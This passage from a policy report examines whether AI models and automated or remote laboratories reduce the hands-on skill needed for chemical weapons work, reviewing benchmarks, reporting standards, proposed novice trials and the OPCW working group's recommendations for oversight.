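A company may classify a model as "High" or "CB-1" only because it couldn't rule out the danger, just as a hospital may isolate a patient with a suspected infection before the test results arrive. The label alone is therefore not evidence that the model has replaced anyone's laboratory training.

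Taking precautions can also reduce a developer's incentive to find out how capable a model is. In its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that once the necessary protections are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical testing with experts for that model, partly because it considered Mythos 5 more capable. It still monitored for chemical risks and blocked some chemical weapons content.

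That is a reasonable policy for a company that hosts its own model. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on monitoring and blocking, so it needs much better evidence about chemistry before release.

### Making test results easier to check

Better reporting would at least show how strong the existing evidence is. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose developers consulted 23 experts, is a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Companies that follow it explain what threat a test is relevant to, how they marked it, which version of the model they tested, whether the model's safeguards were on, how human experts did, and what result would have changed their conclusion.

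Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the three companies' documents and found seven items that none of the companies had satisfied. No company had published an example question, fully described how it got the best answers out of its model, or stated concretely what would prove its conclusion wrong. The companies can't be blamed for missing a standard that didn't exist yet, and Reed and colleagues had picked them because their documents were among the most detailed available.

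Small omissions can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the models pick the one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio ran the version it recommends, in which the models must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

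When details would be dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This seems a sensible compromise for chemistry, where a realistic example question might be hazardous.

The STREAM checklist covers how well a company describes a test, not whether it is the right test, so a company could satisfy every item with purely biological benchmarks. STREAM also offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Gupta and colleagues propose making these studies more comparable by having researchers specify in advance who counts as a novice, which parts of an attack the study covers and how much improvement is material. They chose some of their cut-offs through discussion with experts, so another team could reasonably choose different ones and reach a different conclusion from the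 same data.

### Testing novices on a harmless synthesis

The obvious missing test is to have beginners do chemistry. Researchers could recruit people with no chemistry beyond school, give them a stocked laboratory and a harmless product to make, and let only some of them use a language model. They could measure how much each person made and how pure it was. They could also save the conversations to learn which kinds of advice helped, and repeat the study with newer models to learn whether better models helped more.

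The tasks would need a range of difficulty. Most participants might succeed at making aspirin with or without a model, since students routinely make it in teaching laboratories. Most people likewise succeeded at pipetting in Hong and colleagues' trial. If every task were very hard, the study would again have too few successes to compare. A pilot without AI would help researchers choose tasks between these extremes.

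Safety is the main obstacle to running a chemistry trial with beginners. Making even a harmless product can involve flammable liquids, corrosive substances or harmful fumes, and a beginner's mistake could injure people nearby. A chemistry trial can't remove every hazard without also removing much of the skill being tested, whereas a biology trial can use harmless cells and viruses throughout. A university would have good reason to hesitate before letting untrained people follow a chatbot's instructions in its laboratories.

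The study could take place outside term time in a teaching laboratory, which would already have ventilation, emergency equipment and experienced staff. The researchers could restrict it to procedures that students carry out there, check each participant's plan before work begins and have a chemist stop anything dangerous.

Each precaution would affect the results, however. Safety training teaches some laboratory skill, and a chemist who steps in alerts the novice to a problem the novice may not have noticed. The researchers could treat both groups alike and record every intervention, including whether it came after advice from the model. They could also count a stopped attempt as a failure, since nobody would step in for a person working alone.

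Even a clear result would apply directly only to the procedures in the study. Teachers can choose procedures that tolerate mistakes, which a weapons programme can't do. Someone would have to compare the difficulty of the harmless tasks with that of dangerous ones, and publishing the details could help people trying to make chemical weapons. STREAM's arrangement might work here too, with chemical weapons specialists making the comparison privately and publishing only their conclusion.

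## Whether images and automated laboratories reduce the need for trained hands

The novices in these studies had to notice problems themselves and do all the handling. That could change, because some models can now work from a photograph of an experiment instead of a beginner's description, and automated laboratories can move samples and run instruments. If both keep improving, the skill barrier may be temporary, as it largely was for PCR.

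### Advice from photographs

The UK AI Security Institute has tested how well models give advice from photographs. Each question pairs an image with a message a novice might send when stuck, such as a request for help identifying colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. Human experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the test's three tasks. For a long time, models gave far worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory could. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025.

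A photograph can show the model some of what a beginner fails to mention. The pupil growing crystals could send a picture of the dish, and the model might recognise that the crystals were still damp.

The institute's photograph questions build on its protocol-writing tasks, which seem to be mostly biological. The best evidence for chemistry comes from *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). People with laboratory experience wrote its 756 questions from real laboratory materials, 664 of them on organic synthesis and the rest on materials science. Each question gives the context and evidence such as photographs or instrument readings, then asks for a judgement, such as what has happened or what to do next. The researchers gave 100 of the synthesis questions to people as well as to eight models.

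| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five PhD participants | 45.9% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.7) | 43.7% |
| Five undergraduates | 31.0% |

The gap between the best model and the PhD participants is too small to mean much with only five people in each group. The models were clearly using the pictures, because their average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3% when the researchers swapped in images from other questions. But the models often used the pictures badly. In the imperfect answers from the three best models, 40% of the errors were misreadings of the evidence, and another 36% were explanations or recommendations that didn't fit it.

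Strict marking probably explains part of the PhD participants' low score, but a still picture must also leave out a lot of what a chemist uses. In a laboratory, the participants could have looked more closely or repeated a measurement.

Models can also be inconsistent. On *VIALS* (2026), a test of interpreting images from the life sciences, the two best models averaged only 26.5%, and they got fewer than 17% of the tasks right on all three attempts. A novice may ask only once and so miss the inconsistency that an expert might notice.

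### From good advice to a finished experiment

The institute's photograph test scored the advice without having a novice act on it. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices did the work themselves, and the number of images they uploaded didn't predict success in cell culture. A novice has to take the picture at a useful moment, and some mistakes may not show until it is too late to correct them. The novice also has to make the correction, which may take the hands-on skill they lack.

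Continuous coaching might help more than occasional photographs. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes mixed-reality goggles for people making microscopic devices in a cleanroom. The goggles film the work, track where the wearer is looking, and display the current step and any warnings over the scene. This is much closer to having a teacher in the room than typing questions into a chat window. It could considerably shorten the practice needed, though the wearer still has to do the work by hand. The form of the display may also matter, since volunteers in a study by Romero-Severson and colleagues found video and speech distracting.

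Novices also rely heavily on video demonstrations, so a model that could generate a video of any procedure on request would be valuable. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight leading video-generation models on laboratory procedures and found them unreliable as a sole source of instruction. The videos often kept the scene and objects intact but left out a required action, put it in the wrong order or hid it from view, and a beginner would have little reason to doubt them.

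### Whether small local models can do this

The institute's chart covers only frontier models, so it seems nobody has shown that a model small enough for an ordinary computer can match its results on photographs. This is limited reassurance, since open models usually catch up within months. Specialising in science doesn't guarantee good results, as a very large model built for science had the lowest score on the full set of *LabOPBench* questions, 28.8%.

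The most relevant evidence about fine-tuning comes from research on robots. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a robot in a simulated chemistry laboratory had made a mistake. Four small open models answered correctly between 47% and 60% of the time, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. Three closed models from large companies did no better, at 52% to 57%. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model on simulated successes and failures, and it reached 91% in settings it had seen during training. When it supervised a robot, the robot's success rate rose by 4 to 16 percentage points.

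This is a success for fine-tuning, and it probably depended on so many examples of failure, which published chemistry mostly lacks. But the researchers could produce those examples easily because their simulator caused the failures and recorded when each one happened. Real laboratories don't record failures automatically. Most of the simulated mistakes also concerned how a robot moved and gripped objects or ordered its steps. It is much easier to see that a robot has dropped a beaker than to judge whether the contents are turning out as they should.

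### Laboratories that do the handling

An automated laboratory uses robots and computer-controlled instruments for work that people would otherwise do by hand. In a remote laboratory, often called a cloud laboratory, the customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider runs the experiment at its own site. A self-driving laboratory also automates some of the decisions. Software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out and measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next one.

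Language models can connect an inexperienced user to this equipment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents can already operate laboratory equipment and take instructions in ordinary language. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models control optics experiments using camera images. The models worked out how each adjustment changed the picture, and when a picture was ambiguous they made another adjustment to learn more, which a model that only comments on a photograph cannot do.

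However, the models were given written guidance for each task, and someone had to know enough to provide it. Optics experiments also tolerate mistakes, because a misplaced mirror can usually be moved back. Wang and colleagues point out that many steps in chemistry are irreversible and that a small deviation can ruin a long procedure.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, warns that capable models and remote laboratories make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments, and that the automation helping legitimate researchers also lowers the barrier to misuse.

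### The OPCW working group's assessment

The OPCW set up its working group to find out how AI might affect the Chemical Weapons Convention, for better or worse. The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Its mandate ran throughout 2025 and covered six technical areas, including the automated and remote production of chemicals. The group worked from published research and 26 presentations, and made 16 recommendations in its March 2026 report.

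The group found that less reliance on tacit expertise, combined with remote access to laboratories, could change the traditional signs of chemical weapons activity. Inspectors and governments have long watched for purchases of chemicals and equipment. Someone using a remote laboratory may buy neither, so monitoring purchases alone could miss them.

This finding from a body of specialists is important evidence against treating the skill barrier as permanent. But the examples behind it are largely about planning, such as choosing a synthetic route and improving it over repeated experiments. Software can take over much of that judgement without doing any physical work. Some planning software also runs on the user's own computer, so this part of the change doesn't require a remote laboratory. The group was more tentative about physical work, writing that automated laboratories could serve people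 with varied skills, "potentially including" those without much hands-on experience. That describes what the technology may allow, and it is weaker evidence than a trial in which novices used an automated laboratory.

The group judged that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research settings. It cited a RAND paper that had identified 15 organisations already running commercial remote laboratories. The group expected automated systems to spread as the equipment became more modular and easier to buy. But it cited a review that found their long-term development hard to predict because it depends on cost, intellectual property, safety and security.

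Its advice was to start monitoring now. It recommended that the OPCW:

- follow developments in automated laboratories formally and build the expertise to evaluate them;
- stay in regular contact with the leading academic and industrial developers;
- carry out periodic technical assessments and exercises based on realistic uses;
- pay particular attention to reduced reliance on human expertise, and to forms of oversight that prevent misuse without blocking useful research.

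A slide presentation in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, two people involved in the work, includes the line "AI should augment expertise, not replace it." In context, this is advice about keeping people in control, though it could easily be quoted as a finding that AI can't replace expertise.

### Skilled staff and the cost of automation

Automated laboratories still depend on people who know how to run them. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few systems can design, carry out and analyse experiments with minimal human help. But designers of current systems often assume that the automation will work almost perfectly. Robot arms may follow fixed movements that require every object to be exactly in its preset position.

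Small error rates add up over a long procedure. If each of $n$ operations succeeds with probability $p$, and failures are independent, the chance that the whole run succeeds is

$$P = p^n$$

If each operation succeeded 99% of the time, an invented figure, a run of 50 operations would finish without a fault only about 61% of the time. In the other 39% of runs, someone or something would have to fix the problem.

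When the robot fails, Wu and colleagues let a person take it over by remote control. They tested this on staged faults, such as one in which the robot had dropped a vial and the operator had to pick it up with the robot's arm. They intend the controls to be usable by non-experts, so this sort of rescue may not take much training. But skill at steering the arm doesn't help the operator decide whether the vial's contents are still usable.

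Robots that can cope with a less orderly laboratory are at an earlier stage. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, and tests it in simulation. The paper acknowledges that its results fall well short of a system people would trust with a real experiment, where materials vary and equipment drifts out of adjustment. It also notes that AI can already read the literature and plan experiments, while a human still does the physical work.

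Someone could in principle own an automated laboratory and control it with a local model, but installing the equipment and keeping it working takes a good deal of skill. They would also have to buy the equipment and chemicals, so the traditional signs of a weapons programme would partly return. Cheaper and more reliable machines would weaken this argument, and the OPCW working group is right to watch for them.

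### Records and outside oversight

A remote laboratory removes most of these burdens because the provider supplies the equipment and staff. But it also brings an outside company back into the work. Even if the customer uses a local model, the provider receives the instructions, handles the materials and can refuse the job.

The OPCW working group writes that automated laboratories may also offer standardised protocols and digital audit trails, though the benefit depends on how people design and govern them. The group sees a growing role for controls on who can use a platform and for records of what users ask it to do. It also wants outreach to encourage remote laboratories to check who their customers are and to have a process for recognising suspicious requests.

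*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, recommends letting a language model propose experiments without giving it unrestricted authority to make the machines carry them out. The safeguards would be identity checks, limits on chemicals and hardware, approval in stages and an independent emergency stop. The review adds that safety can't depend solely on one generative model approving another's plans.

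These controls would apply whether the instructions came from a closed model, a fine-tuned local one or a chemist. That makes them especially useful against local models, which a developer can't monitor or recall. They wouldn't stop a person who follows a local model's advice by hand, but that person would still need the skill that the remote laboratory would have supplied.
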